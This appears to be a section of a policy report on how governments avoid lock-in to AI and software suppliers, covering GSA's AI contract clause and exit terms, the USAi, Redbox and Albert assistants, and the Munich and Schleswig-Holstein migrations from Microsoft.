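Suppliers' objections to the exit terms are partly about cost. Suppliers generally sell the same product to everyone, so a rule that only one customer wants may require separate systems and new commitments from their own suppliers. The software industry group BSA asked GSA to revise the requirements on data portability and notice of changes. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, objected that some obligations would be unworkable for developers of open-weight models, who may have no contract with the seller. If suppliers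 pass these costs on, agencies will pay for their exit rights through higher prices.

Tillipman supports exit rights more than the suppliers do, and says the government should insist on them, "Full stop". She thinks the open formats and export tools serve that purpose. The ban on technologies that create dependencies goes further, because it tells suppliers how to build their products when the government only needs to be able to leave.

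Her main criticism is that the draft had too many aims. The clause protected data and guaranteed portability, but it also required AI to be American, barred suppliers from refusing lawful government requests, and required "neutral, nonpartisan" answers under a presidential order against "woke AI". Some of these aims conflict. Prohibiting foreign AI leaves an agency fewer suppliers to move to, which weakens the threat to leave that the portability terms are supposed to create.

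The draft also put much of the burden on small firms. A company that sells a document tool built on Claude would have been responsible for Anthropic's compliance, although it could neither check nor enforce that compliance. Tillipman expects large suppliers to absorb or negotiate around such costs more easily than small ones. Over time, that could leave the government with the few big companies it was trying not to depend on.

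She concedes that there is a serious argument for the draft. Most agencies lack the staff to negotiate good terms one contract at a time, so a strong default may be the only protection they get. GAO's interviews support this, but they are evidence for a standard set of exit terms that a contracting officer can use without expert help. Those terms would be easier to use, and harder for industry to resist, without the rules on ideology and national origin.

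### The clause that took effect

GSA published a narrower draft in June 2026, limited to language models that process government data. In *The Most Important Phrase in GSA’s Revised AI Clause Has No Definition*, Tillipman (2026) called the draft "a dramatic improvement" but complained that it did not define the "government usage context" it protected. Without a definition, suppliers would decide which usage records they could keep and learn from.

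The final version followed at the end of September. According to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it includes a definition close to one Tillipman had proposed and mostly drops the language about "unbiased AI principles". GSA issued it as a "class deviation", a change to its rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. It has been mandatory in new contracts since 19 October, and contracting officers may add it to existing ones. According to Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, GSA also planned to include it in the November update of its main contract schedule.

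*'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, called GSA's final terms a significant improvement, while an industry alliance said several areas could still discourage technology companies from selling to the government. Palantir, which had asked GSA to withdraw the rule, did not comment.

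*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) explains the final clause's rules on model retirement. Before a supplier replaces a model, it must make "reasonable efforts" to let the agency use the old and new ones side by side for at least 30 days, or 15 for a minor version. The agency may run its own automated tests on the system that its staff use. If the supplier finds that a change has made the product materially worse, it must tell the agency within seven days of finding out.

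"Reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee, and 30 days is short. The benefits office needed about 243 hours to check a new model. One person working 40 hours a week has about 170 hours in 30 days, so the office would need a second person for part of the time. It would also need its test cases ready beforehand, or it would spend the 30 days writing them.

The protection is weaker when the agency buys through an intermediary, because the intermediary does not choose the retirement date. It only has to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and do its best to provide the new model. In a current example from Zava, Anthropic told developers on 30 September 2026 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. A reseller could have waited until 7 October to tell its government customers, leaving them 54 days.

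The 30-day overlap is still the most useful protection against a forced change of model in these rules and contract terms, since the European rules help customers leave a supplier but not keep their present model. It is too early to judge how well the overlap works, and the first real test will be whether suppliers provide both the old and new models at once when they retire a model mid-contract.

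### A set of exit terms

No single set of rules or contract terms gives a buyer everything it needs, but a public body can combine the best parts in its own contract. The table lists what the benefits office might ask for before its staff start using the assistant.

| Term | What the contract should fix | Risk it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later price | A percentage discount or a dollar price, whichever is lower, for several years | A jump at renewal | A bill that grows with use |
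| Retirement | 90 days' notice, with the old and new models both available | A forced change that nobody has tested | Dates set by another company |
| Export | Prompts, logs, settings and fine-tuning examples in open formats, at any time | Losing the records and the work put into them | Retesting everything on a new model |
| Transition | Monthly extensions at the old price, and help at agreed rates | A gap in the service | Retraining staff |
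| Payment | Payment for finished stages, with some held back | Paying for work a failed supplier never delivers | Replacing the service |

The price term is the most valuable when the office becomes more dependent on the product than it expected. In the worst case of the earlier example, the incumbent could charge $440 per user a year. A contract that capped the price at $290 for the three years after the promotion would have saved the office $150 per user a year, or $450,000 over the three years for a thousand caseworkers.

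But a supplier is unlikely to agree to a price cap for nothing. If it opens at $1 because it expects to raise the price later, it will ask for more at the start under a firm cap. In the two-period model, a buyer with a cap pays about the same in total, with a higher price in the first year and a smaller increase afterwards. That is probably better for a public body with yearly budgets. The buyer also learns something by asking for a cap, because a supplier that refuses any cap is keeping the option of a large increase.

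When the office pays by the token, the contract should cap the price per token, and the office should set its own limit on total spending. The contract also needs to specify which models the cap covers. Otherwise the supplier can keep the old model at the agreed price until its retirement date and charge more for its successor.

The export term has to list the items, because "all customer data" may not include the instructions the office's staff wrote in the supplier's editing tool. For a search archive, the list should include the text of every passage as well as the embeddings. For fine-tuning, it should include the training examples and settings. The office should keep its test cases and their results outside the supplier's system from the start. Zava points out that OpenAI planned to shut down its service for testing models on 30 November, the same day Anthropic retired Sonnet 4.5.

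An export right that has never been used may fail when the office needs it. The office could request a complete export during the first year and load it into another product. If the conversations arrive without their dates or links to claims, the office still has time to insist on a repair while the supplier wants the renewal. The final GSA clause requires suppliers to delete fine-tuned models, embeddings and indexes when a contract closes, unless the agency tells them otherwise in writing. This protects claimants' privacy, but an office that checks its export only after the deletion will have nothing to compare it with.

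A benefits office would probably benefit more from the right to stay a few more months at the old price than from consultants to help with the transition. Running both services for three months would cost about $72,500 at $290 per user a year, and would let caseworkers switch in groups while the office keeps processing claims. The terms for the NHS's platform go further, with a reported two years of support. That is sensible for software connected to the records of more than a hundred hospital trusts, but excessive for a chatbot.

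Some risks remain whatever the contract terms. An exit clause cannot change the habits of caseworkers who have used one assistant for three years, or bring back colleagues who knew how to do the work without it. The office can reduce these risks only during the contract, for example by having one team use a rival product or by continuing to train staff in the manual procedure.

A contract also cannot make a bankrupt supplier perform. A promise of transition help from AllHere, the company behind the Los Angeles schools chatbot, would have been of little use after it furloughed most of its staff. Holding back some of the payment and keeping its own copies of the data would have helped the district. A contract can secure both before a supplier fails by requiring payment in stages and regular data exports, instead of a single export at the end.

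A supplier's promises also cannot override a government order, as agencies that lost Claude found in 2026. Exit rights do not help when prices rise across the whole market, though a price cap would protect the office until the contract ended.

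## AI assistants run by governments: USAi, Redbox and Albert

Contract terms can make it easier to leave a supplier, but the supplier still owns the product. The American, British and French governments have each tried running an assistant themselves and buying or downloading only the model behind it. This should make it cheaper to change models, but the government must then maintain the product, and the officials who use it come to depend on the public body that runs it.

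### How a model gateway works

Suppose the benefits office sets up a model gateway, the layer between applications and several suppliers' models that Smith wants universities to control. A caseworker logs in with an ordinary work account and types a question into the office's own chat window. The gateway checks who is asking and whether they have any budget left for the week. It adds the office's standing instructions, records the request and sends it to a model through the office's account with the supplier. It then logs the tokens and cost and displays the model's answer.

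If the model's supplier doubles its price, an administrator changes one setting to send new questions to a rival's model. Caseworkers keep the same interface and log-in, and their old conversations stay in the office's own records.

Software can also send requests to USAi, the gateway that GSA runs for US federal agencies. The requests use a format modelled on OpenAI's, and each one specifies a model, so a programmer can replace GPT with Claude by changing the model name. GSA says agencies can choose the best model for each task "without being locked into a single provider's platform".

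The models available through the USAi gateway differ in what they can do. According to GSA's *API Documentation*, Claude Sonnet can read a PDF that contains only scanned pages, but Meta's Llama cannot. The gateway also does not yet support audio or "structured output", which makes a model answer in a fixed format that another program can read. An office that needs either one has to go directly to a supplier.

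Switching models on USAi can also change the safety filters. When an agency's software calls an OpenAI or xAI model, a Microsoft filter checks for violent, sexual and hateful material and for hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. For models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, GSA adds nothing to the developer's own protections. A team that switched its application from GPT to Claude would lose the Microsoft filter and might not notice. GSA tells teams to repeat their tests whenever they change models.

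| Cost of changing models | Effect of a gateway |
|---|---|
| Learning a new interface | Removes it |
| Moving old conversations | Removes it, if the gateway stores them |
| New contract and security approval | Removes most of it for models already on the gateway |
| Rewriting connections to other software | Removes most of it |
| Retesting prompts and checking accuracy | Leaves it |
| Rebuilding a search index | Leaves it, if the embedding model changes |
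| Replacing a fine-tuned model | Leaves it |

In the earlier examples, switching supplier cost the benefits office $150 per caseworker. That included about $12,000 to test a new model and about $2,500 to rebuild and check the search index. If a gateway removed every other cost, switching would cost about $15 per caseworker, and the premium an incumbent could charge over a three-year contract would fall from $50 to $5 per caseworker per year.

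However, somebody has to run the gateway. If two engineers cost $300,000 a year, the office would spend $300 per caseworker to avoid a premium of at most $45. On these invented figures, a gateway saves money only above about 6,700 users, unless the office also values protection against a sudden cut-off. A small office is therefore better off sharing a gateway, which is the main argument for a central one.

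### USAi

USAi grew out of GSAi, a chatbot that GSA introduced for its own staff in March 2025. FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* reported that USAi would open that August with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. It has a chat window, a way to connect agencies' own software, and a console where managers can see how much their staff use it.

GSA's chief information officer, David Shive, described USAi as a "model garden" from which users could pick models with different strengths. GSA tests each model for harmful output, answer quality and resistance to deliberate attack before adding it, and agencies can see the results. At the launch, GSA presented USAi as a way to find out what works before buying anything. An office can therefore compare suppliers before depending on one.

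According to Nextgov/FCW's *GSA to require agencies to pay for USAi*, 15 agencies were using the platform in April 2026 and others were on a waiting list. By then it also offered models from Amazon, Microsoft and xAI. In June, GSA's deputy administrator, Michael Lynch, said more than 25 agencies had joined and GSA planned to add 60 more by the end of the year (MeriTalk, 2026). Some of these agencies may have only a few users.

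Small agencies probably gain the most from USAi. GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* reports that one told GSA it could not have had these capabilities on its own, though GSA chose which comments to publish. Larger agencies may gain a wider choice of models. Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said in MeriTalk's *GSA Weighs Cost Model for USAi Platform in 2027* (2026) that many agencies have access to only one or two of the big cloud companies, which limits the models they can use. He described USAi as an addition to what agencies already buy and said it was not meant to compete directly with industry.

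### Removing Claude from the gateway

The February 2026 order against Claude tested whether the models on USAi were interchangeable. GSA removed Anthropic from the platform on the day of the order and restored it in April, after the court's injunction. Users of the chat window could presumably move to GPT or Gemini without a new log-in or contract. The number of agencies on USAi grew from 15 in April to more than 25 in June, so the removal evidently did not deter them from joining.

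GSA has not published data on how much work the removal of Claude interrupted. Switching models was easier in the chat window than in any program that specified Claude by name, which would have needed a new model name and new tests. USAi was still a trial platform at the time, so there may have been few such programs.

The episode also showed a risk of shared gateways. Agencies with their own contracts could use the six-month phase-out, but those that used Claude only through USAi could not, because GSA removed it for all of them at once. GSA could do this because it controls the gateway centrally, which also lets it add a model for everyone in a day.

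USAi again offers many Claude models, with GSA's documentation listing 27 models in total, ten from Anthropic and ten from OpenAI. The gateway cannot protect agencies when a vendor retires a model. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 is on the list but due for retirement on 30 November, and an agency that built an application around it has to test a replacement like any other customer.

### From a free trial to a platform fee

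GSA launched USAi as a free six-month trial, but the trial lasted just over a year. Dille (2026) dates the end of the free period to 1 September 2026, when GSA's website began listing the price as a "platform fee plus passthrough usage costs". Agencies therefore pay the suppliers' charges for the models plus a fee to GSA for running the platform.

A public platform can thus follow the same path as the one-dollar chatbots, starting free and charging once people have begun to rely on it. FedScoop's *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* noted that the $1 offers from OpenAI and Anthropic were due to expire at the end of the same month, so an agency counting on USAi as its free alternative was about to lose both free access to USAi and the $1 offers.

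GSA's *Summary of the FY 2027 Request*, published in April, stated that USAi would move to a "cost-recoverable model" in the financial year starting in October. This gave agencies about five months' warning but no price, so they could not have budgeted for the charge any better than for a supplier's renewal price. GSA did not answer reporters' questions about the rates in September, and on the *Partnerships* page of the USAi site it promised only to announce them soon.

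GSA has less reason than a company to exploit the agencies that depend on it, since it aims to recover its costs, not make a profit. A spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that charging for USAi would pay for security and infrastructure and let the platform grow without relying only on congressional funding. The office that runs USAi has struggled to recover its costs on other services, according to the same report, so GSA has a practical reason to start charging early.

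Even if the platform charges agencies only enough to recover its costs, the price can rise as agencies leave, because fewer of them share the fixed costs. The real figures are not public, but suppose staff and security cost $6 million a year. If 85 agencies share that equally, roughly the number GSA hoped to have by the end of 2026, each pays about $71,000. If only 25 stay, each pays $240,000, and some of those will then want to leave as well.

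An agency also has to judge what it gets for the USAi fee. OpenAI's own agreement with GSA has no platform fee, so an agency that wants only ChatGPT can get it without paying for USAi. Ryan Palmer, who leads GSA's AI architecture work, argued in FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026) that agencies save months of security approvals and trials because GSA does the "boring" work for them. Otherwise, he said, agencies end up solving the same problems repeatedly in different ways. This is a good argument for an agency with no AI tools, but it is weaker for a department like HHS that has already approved several.

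The gateway's use-based charges create the same budgeting problem as the new supplier agreements. Whitman told MeriTalk that the trial had shown a wide gap between heavy and light users. He saw this as a reason to pay by consumption and to control consumption centrally, because use "can get out of hand real quick". USAi lets an agency set a weekly limit on what each person spends through the programming connection. Once someone reaches the limit, the gateway blocks their requests until the next week.

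Leaving USAi should be easier than leaving most commercial products. Its format is modelled on OpenAI's, which many other suppliers also accept, so a program written for USAi could often move to another service with a new address and access key. The security approvals would be harder. An agency that joined USAi to avoid that work would have to do it when it left, which could take the months that Palmer says GSA saves agencies.

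GSA describes USAi as government-owned, but this applies only to the platform, not to the models and cloud services it relies on. Almost all the models are proprietary, and even the clearest exception, Llama 4 Maverick, runs on a commercial cloud. USAi gets the models through Google, Microsoft and Amazon services, so any change in those companies' prices passes directly to agencies, as is explicit in the new price formula.

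Government staff maintain USAi, though some were on short appointments. The team that built the chat window included members of the US Digital Corps, a two-year early-career fellowship. GSA planned to move existing fellows into permanent government jobs during 2026, but not necessarily on USAi. The platform has continued through the departures of several GSA leaders, including the deputy administrator who launched it. Whether it continues after free access ends depends on how many agencies decide to pay.

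### Redbox, the British assistant

Britain's Redbox, named after the red briefcases that carry ministers' papers, did not survive in its original form after a change of priorities. The Incubator for AI, a small government team of engineers, built it to search and summarise official documents and help officials prepare briefings. According to the BBC's *AI chatbot for civil servants moves a step closer*, the ultimate aim was to give it to every civil servant.

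According to DSIT's *Redbox*, the technology department's public record of the tool, the team built Redbox because civil servants had no language-model product for material up to the "official sensitive" level and the Cabinet Office banned ChatGPT. Redbox gave them approved access to commercial models through a government interface. Gould (2025), in *Government Departments*, told Parliament that by June 2025 it was open to all business units in the Cabinet Office. Many of the people with access may not have used it.

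There is little evidence on Redbox's quality. Global Government Forum, a publisher for civil servants, tried the tool in July 2024 on ten transcripts from its own research. Its *Digital Leaders Study 2024* reports that the results were generally good, with some poorer answers, and that the researchers used them to support their own analysis, not replace it. A test of this size, with no comparison against ChatGPT or a human summary, cannot show whether Redbox was worth its cost.

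The UK government published Redbox's code, but the tool ran on proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to a freedom of information request reported in *UK government rollout of Humphrey AI tool raises fears*, a news article stored by News Sniffer. Having three suppliers protected Redbox if one raised its price or retired a model, but a US rule restricting all American models would have left it without any.

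Meanwhile, departments were gaining an alternative to Redbox. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, reported to Parliament in *Monday 2nd June 2025* that the government had tested Microsoft 365 Copilot with 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations from September to December 2024. Based on participants' own estimates, the government concluded that Copilot could save each of them nearly two weeks a year. Departments already used Microsoft's office software, so they could add Copilot without adopting a new interface.

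The Incubator for AI retired the Redbox code in December 2025. Global Government Forum's *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* reports that the technology department closed several other AI pilots, including a tool for searching parliamentary debates, a chatbot for Citizens Advice advisers and an assistant for pharmacists. The minister responsible, Ian Murray, said the changes would speed up support for the public, and that people without a safety net suffer most when ageing systems fail.

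Murray's reason for the closure concerned where the department should spend its effort, so the closure does not show that Redbox worked badly. It also does not show that Copilot replaced Redbox, but the arrival of commercial assistants must have made Redbox easier to close, because officials who could use Copilot would miss it less than those with no other approved tool.

The Department for Business and Trade kept developing its own version of Redbox after the original team stopped. Its engineers had spent two years changing the tool to suit their own civil servants, and by then the two versions had little in common. *From Redbox to DBT Assist* (Dennen and Chernbumroong, 2026) explains that the department renamed its version because the old name belonged to the Incubator's project.

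This is the best evidence in the three cases that open-source software can protect its users. If a company had closed Redbox, the department would have lost the product on the closing date, as the London hospitals lost Streams. Besides the code, the department needed its engineers, who understood it and were already maintaining their own version. A department that had relied on the Incubator to run Redbox would have had the same legal right to continue, but probably nobody to do the work.

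### Albert, the French assistant

France went further than Britain or the United States by choosing open-weight models that it could run itself. Its interministerial digital directorate, DINUM, built Albert on models from Meta's Llama family and from the French company Mistral. DINUM runs them on computers it controls, so it does not have to send officials' questions to either company.

Gabriel Attal, then prime minister, presented Albert in April 2024 as a tool for advisers at France Services, a network of walk-in centres where people get help with matters such as taxes, pensions and benefits. An adviser could type in a visitor's question, and Albert would search official guidance and draft an answer with links to its sources.

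France Services was a difficult place to start using Albert, because a visitor who gets a wrong answer may miss a deadline or lose a payment. The adviser therefore has to check each draft against the official page, and if that takes as long as finding the page, the assistant saves no time. The rollout across the network was slower and harder than the 2024 presentation had suggested, and DINUM put more of its effort into services for other public bodies.

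The most useful of these is Albert API, a gateway that gives ministries and agencies access to the open-weight models that DINUM hosts. It uses the same common request format as USAi, and a ministry can build its own chatbot on it without running any models. Because the code is public, a ministry could in principle run the whole system elsewhere if DINUM closed it, but it would need its own computers and engineers, much more than the British business department needed to keep its version of Redbox.

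Open weights do not make a government independent of its suppliers, as Mistral's role shows. The company publishes some of its models for anyone to download and sells others only as a service. In late 2025 DINUM began testing a general assistant for civil servants that uses Mistral's models, and Mistral is an obvious choice for a government that wants a European supplier. If Mistral later chose not to publish its best models, the copies DINUM already had would keep working but become outdated.

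DINUM could replace Mistral's models with another company's open-weight models, but many of the strongest are Chinese. A French ministry might refuse those on security or political grounds, which would leave fewer alternatives, as the American preference for American-made models does on USAi.

### Code, weights and computers

The word "sovereign" often covers all three layers of these services, though a government can control one of them without controlling the others.

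| Service | Application | Models | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAi | Government-owned | Almost all proprietary | Google, Microsoft and Amazon clouds |
| Redbox | Published code | Proprietary | Suppliers' or their licensed hosts' |
| Albert | Published code | Open-weight | Under the state's control |

Controlling each layer protects against a different risk. Control of the application keeps conversations, log-ins and staff habits in place when the model changes. Open weights keep a model available if its developer retires it, raises the price or is ordered by a foreign government to withdraw it. Control of the computers protects against the cloud company failing or raising its prices. If the benefits office is mainly worried about a steep renewal price, a gateway to several proprietary models would protect it almost as well as Albert's design, with much less work. A foreign ministry worried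 about American export rules would also need an open-weight model behind the gateway.

A public body's own decisions threaten all of these designs. GSA removed Claude from USAi on the president's instructions, and the Incubator closed Redbox after its department changed its priorities. Attal left office as prime minister a few months after presenting Albert. Each service also competes for funding every year with systems that pay pensions and collect taxes. Commercial suppliers fail or lose interest too, but a company with millions of paying users has a commercial reason to keep a popular assistant running, which a ministry running a pilot project lacks.

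A department that joins a government assistant should ask for the same terms it would want from a company: notice before a closure, an export of its conversations and a price for later years. USAi's agreements with agencies are memorandums of understanding, which are usually less binding than commercial contracts, and another part of the same government cannot easily sue GSA. The department therefore also needs someone on staff who knows how to connect its prompts to another system.

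## Replacing Microsoft office software in Munich and Schleswig-Holstein

The longest-running evidence on whether open-source software lets a government leave a supplier comes from office software, not AI. Starting in 2004, Munich's city government moved most of its desktop computers from Microsoft products to free ones, but it voted in 2017 to go back. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein began a similar move in 2024 and was still working on it in late 2026.

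### Munich's move to Linux

In 2003 Munich had about 14,000 computers running Windows NT 4, which Microsoft was about to stop supporting. The city had to replace its software anyway, so leaving Microsoft cost less than it would have a few years earlier. Switching AI suppliers likewise costs less when a supplier retires a model and an office must rewrite its prompts. Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, lobbied the mayor, and the company cut its offer by about a third, but the council still chose Linux, a free operating system. The discount suggests that an open-source alternative can lower the price even for a buyer that stays, as long as the supplier believes the buyer might leave.

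Munich's project, called LiMux, used the city's own version of Linux with a free office suite, first OpenOffice and later LibreOffice. By 2012 the city had moved 12,600 of its 15,500 desktops, and by the end of 2013 nearly 15,000. Installing the software was easier than converting the files staff had made with the old software. Departments had roughly 20,000 templates, forms and macros (small programs inside a document that automate steps such as filling in an address). Many had to be rewritten or merged, and the city wrote its own tool to manage letterheads and forms. It also kept some Windows machines for specialist programs that would not run on Linux.

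### Two estimates €55 million apart

In late 2012 Munich told its city council that LiMux had saved about €11 million compared with staying on Microsoft products. A few months later, the German press reported that a Hewlett-Packard study commissioned by Microsoft had concluded the city would have saved almost €44 million by staying.

| Estimate | Cost of Linux and free office software | Cost of Microsoft products | Microsoft products assumed |
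|---|---|---|---|
| City of Munich | €23 million | €34 million | Windows 7 and a recent Office |
| Hewlett-Packard for Microsoft | €61 million | €17 million | Windows XP and Office 2003 |

Much of the gap on the Microsoft side comes from the last column. Hewlett-Packard compared LiMux with two Microsoft products that were about ten years old. Microsoft was due to stop supporting both in April 2014, so a city that had chosen them would soon have had to pay for another upgrade. The city's comparison with Windows 7 is therefore fairer.

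The disagreement over what Linux cost is harder to settle. Some of the work, such as tidying up thousands of templates, would probably have been useful in any migration, so an estimate that charges all of it to Linux is too high. But the city had an interest in showing that its flagship project had succeeded, and its figure covered the project's budget but not the hours staff lost when documents arrived with broken layouts. Both numbers depend on a guess about what the city would otherwise have bought, as GSA's savings figures for the OneGov deals do.

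### Why Munich went back

Munich staff complained that documents from outside the city did not display properly, that mail and calendars worked badly together and that phones were hard to connect. In 2015 two councillors from the conservative CSU asked for Windows and Microsoft Office on their city laptops, which they said were barely usable without them. In 2012 Christian Ude, the Social Democratic mayor who had started the project, had reported that monthly complaints fell from 70 to 46 while Linux desktops rose from 1,500 to 9,500. Help desk complaints are a weak measure, though, because staff may stop reporting problems that nobody fixes.

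Ude left office in 2014. His successor, Dieter Reiter, from the same party, had described himself as a Microsoft fan and ordered a review of the city's IT. The consultants, led by Accenture, found mainly organisational faults. Responsibility was split between several IT units, and upgrades took so long that many staff were using outdated software. Critics pointed out that Accenture ran a joint venture with Microsoft, and that Microsoft had moved its German headquarters into the city in 2016. Reiter denied that this had influenced him, and there is no evidence that it did.

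In November 2017 Munich's council voted to return to Windows by 2020, at a cost of around €50 million for some 29,000 computers. The city therefore paid to switch twice, spending roughly €1,500 per computer to move to Linux and about €1,700 to move back. After the 2020 local elections, a new coalition of Greens and Social Democrats said that the city would prefer free software in future, but it did not restore LiMux.

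Munich's return to Windows shows that free software cannot stop a government from changing its mind. The city could have kept using the code, but the council no longer wanted to. The return doesn't show that Linux was unfit for office work, since the consultants' main criticisms would also have applied to a city with the same organisation that used Windows.

### Schleswig-Holstein's figures

The German state of Schleswig-Holstein announced that it would move about 30,000 systems to open-source software, according to Computing's *German state Schleswig-Holstein ditches Windows for Linux*. It planned to replace Microsoft Office with LibreOffice first, then replace its mail, file-sharing and telephone systems, and finally Windows. In slides, the digitalisation minister, Schrödter (2024), tied the timetable to the autumn of 2025, when Microsoft would stop supporting Office 2016. As in Munich,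 staying with Microsoft would also have cost money at that point.

*Schleswig-Holstein drives forward the widespread use of open source* (heise online) gives around 25,000 workstations for LibreOffice, while *Was wir gerade machen, ist einzigartig* (Niemeyer, 2026) gives 60,000 computers for the whole programme. The larger figure probably includes teachers.

heise online's *Goodbye, Microsoft* reports the state's main financial claims, published in late 2025. The ministry expected to save more than €15 million in licence costs in 2026 and a similar amount in later years, against a one-off investment of €9 million in 2026. At that rate, the savings would cover the investment in about seven months. Almost 80% of workplaces outside the tax administration had moved to LibreOffice. The rest still needed Word or Excel because specialist programs depended on them, and the tax offices had a separate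 timetable agreed by the German states' finance ministers.

Schleswig-Holstein's departments removed Office 2016 in October 2025 but could apply to keep OneNote, Microsoft's note-taking program, until the end of 2026, according to the parliamentary answer *Ersatz von Microsoft OneNote* (Schleswig-Holsteinischer Landtag, 2025). The interior ministry received ten licences and the police 45, on condition that they showed how they would stop using OneNote. The opposition politician who had asked the question complained that the replacement lacked functions staff needed. The government replied that it had never aimed to rebuild Microsoft's products exactly, and that staff who used OneNote to document complex cases should use specialist software instead.

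### Slow calendars and unhappy judges

The worst documented failure occurred during the move from Microsoft's mail system to Open-Xchange, an open-source product. According to the minister's letter to parliament, Staatskanzlei Schleswig-Holstein's *Migration der Landesverwaltung auf Open-Xchange* (2025), the state transferred everyone's complete mailbox automatically to spare staff from sorting through old appointments. By mid-September 2025 it had moved more than 29,000 accounts and over nine million calendar entries, many with documents attached. The database could not handle the load, and delays in scheduling meetings were at times "no longer acceptable", in the minister's words. Engineers reorganised the database over several evenings, and the state postponed part of the police force's move by a few weeks.

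Mail itself kept working because it ran on a separate component. The supplier also agreed to include a faster version of the database queries in its next release for all customers. The state finished the switch in early October 2025, according to *So viele der Beschäftigten sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026), within days of the minister's target.

Some politicians and staff were dissatisfied despite this quick repair. On 24 September 2025 the liberal FDP asked Schleswig-Holstein's state parliament to declare the government responsible for the switch, but the governing parties, the conservative CDU and the Greens, passed their own motion on digital sovereignty instead. The German computer magazine c't (2025) reported that Verdi, the public-sector union, had complained of extra work and too little training. Kianusch Stender, a Social Democrat in the state parliament, told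 a local newspaper that far fewer than 80% of employees could work properly with the new programs, regardless of the official share of converted workplaces.

In September 2026 an association of judges in Schleswig-Holstein surveyed its colleagues online about the courts' software and received more than 300 replies. *Ergebnisse zur Umfrage der NRV SH zur E-Akte und den Open-Source-Produkten* (Künssler-McIlwain, 2026) reports that 64% rated the system's performance as rather poor or very poor, and puts the extra effort at 24.3%. But the courts were also introducing an electronic case file, and the published results don't separate its faults from those of the open-source programs. Judges with a grievance were also more likely to answer. So although the survey is good evidence that the courts' computers worked badly, it is only weak evidence that LibreOffice was the cause.

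A broader study of state employees, published a year after the mail switch, found that 49% viewed the change positively, according to ntv's *49 Prozent sehen Open Source in Landesverwaltung positiv* (2026). Some of the other 51% may have been neutral, but the result is still modest for a programme that depends on staff accepting it.

Schleswig-Holstein has only just begun replacing Windows. Schrödter (2026) posted in August that his office, the State Chancellery, had started swapping its Windows computers for Linux ones, and heise online (2026) reported that over 200 staff had moved by late September. That is less than 1% of the state's 30,000 workplaces.

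### What the €15 million leaves out

The licence saving of €15 million a year comes to €500 for each of 30,000 workplaces. This is between the yearly list prices of Microsoft's E3 and E5 suites, although the state had been using Office 2016, a much older product. The baseline may therefore be the price of the new subscription that the state avoided buying, rather than what it used to pay. That comparison is reasonable because Office 2016 was losing support, and Microsoft's July 2026 price rises have probably made the avoided subscription more expensive. If so, however, the state's budget may not have fallen by €15 million.

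According to slides by Schrödter, the €15 million licence saving dates to 2025, and the state reinvested it in open-source software, local expertise and resilience. The state pays companies and its public IT provider, Dataport, to maintain the new programs. The published figures leave out this yearly cost, so they show how much spending has moved away from Microsoft but not how much less the state spends overall.

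The €9 million covers only 2026. It excludes earlier work such as LibreOffice training and the mail migration, and it may not include what other departments and software companies spend to make specialist programs work without Word and Excel. Offices that need Microsoft licences during the transition have to pay for two systems.

The largest omission from the savings figure is probably staff time. If an hour of work costs €50, the annual saving of €15 million equals 300,000 hours, or ten hours per employee. If each employee lost a quarter of an hour a week to slow calendars and broken layouts, that would cancel the saving. In 2026, after the €9 million investment, the margin is four hours per person. Staff would also have lost some time moving to a newer Microsoft Office, so only the difference counts against open source, and nobody has published a measurement of it.

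A Swiss study reported in Netzwoche's *So aufwändig wird die Microsoft-365-Ablösung für Schweizer Verwaltungen* (2026) similarly concluded that public bodies replacing Microsoft 365 should expect high costs, extra work for staff and some lost functions. A government can still reasonably accept a higher cost in return for independence, the reason Schleswig-Holstein gives most often, but it should then present any saving as a bonus.

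### Comparing the two

| | Munich | Schleswig-Holstein |
|---|---|---|
| Political backing | Lost its main supporter in 2014 | CDU and Greens in favour, with an election due in 2027 |
| IT organisation | Many separate departmental units at the start | Central management and one public provider |
| Linux | The city's own version | A professionally supported version |
| Specialist programs | Some Windows machines kept | About 20% of workplaces still tied to Word or Excel, plus the tax offices |
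| Exchanging files | Frequent trouble with outside documents | Mostly workable, according to the state |

Central IT gives Schleswig-Holstein an advantage. When the calendars slowed down, one provider and one supplier could fix the system for everybody, whereas Munich started with about twenty IT units that each worked differently. A supported version of Linux should also age better than one that a city has to maintain alone.

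Specialist programs are a problem in both places because neither government controls them. A company that sells software for land registers or building permits may have designed it to open Word automatically, and has little reason to change that for one customer. Schrödter (2025) named these programs and their makers among the main obstacles. The last 20% of workplaces may therefore be harder to move than the first 80%.

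How easily an office can exchange files depends on what software others use. Schleswig-Holstein's IT chief told c't that normal cooperation between LibreOffice and Microsoft Office users was quite feasible, although converted files and embedded objects could cause errors. Local governments in the state choose their own software, however. The IT provider for the county of Rendsburg-Eckernförde regularly reviews open-source alternatives and has decided against LibreOffice as its standard, partly because it considers Microsoft 365 a different kind of system. Munich had to deal with this problem largely alone. Schleswig-Holstein may not have to, since Mecklenburg-Vorpommern plans a similar change for more than 50,000 staff together with a neighbouring state, according to taz's *Digitale Unabhängigkeit* (2026).

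Munich's project continued for a decade despite technical problems and ended three years after a change of mayor. Schleswig-Holstein's programme has not yet gone through a change of government, so it is unclear whether its political support would last.

### How much of this applies to AI

Changing an AI model should be easier than changing an office suite. The benefits office needs about 60 hours to test its prompts on a new model, at one hour per prompt. At the same rate, testing Munich's 20,000 templates, forms and macros would have taken one person about twelve years. Unlike a prompt, a macro written for Word may not run in other software.

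File exchange is also less of a problem with AI models. A claimant who receives a letter cannot tell which model helped to draft it, so an office can change models without asking anyone outside to adapt. But the connections between an assistant and other software can hold an office back as firmly as Munich's specialist programs did. A council that relies on Copilot in Word has one more reason to keep Word, and a government that leaves Microsoft's suite has to find another assistant. Schleswig-Holstein's programme now includes AI assistance, according to The Drop Times' *Schleswig-Holstein Advances Open-Source Migration Across State IT*.

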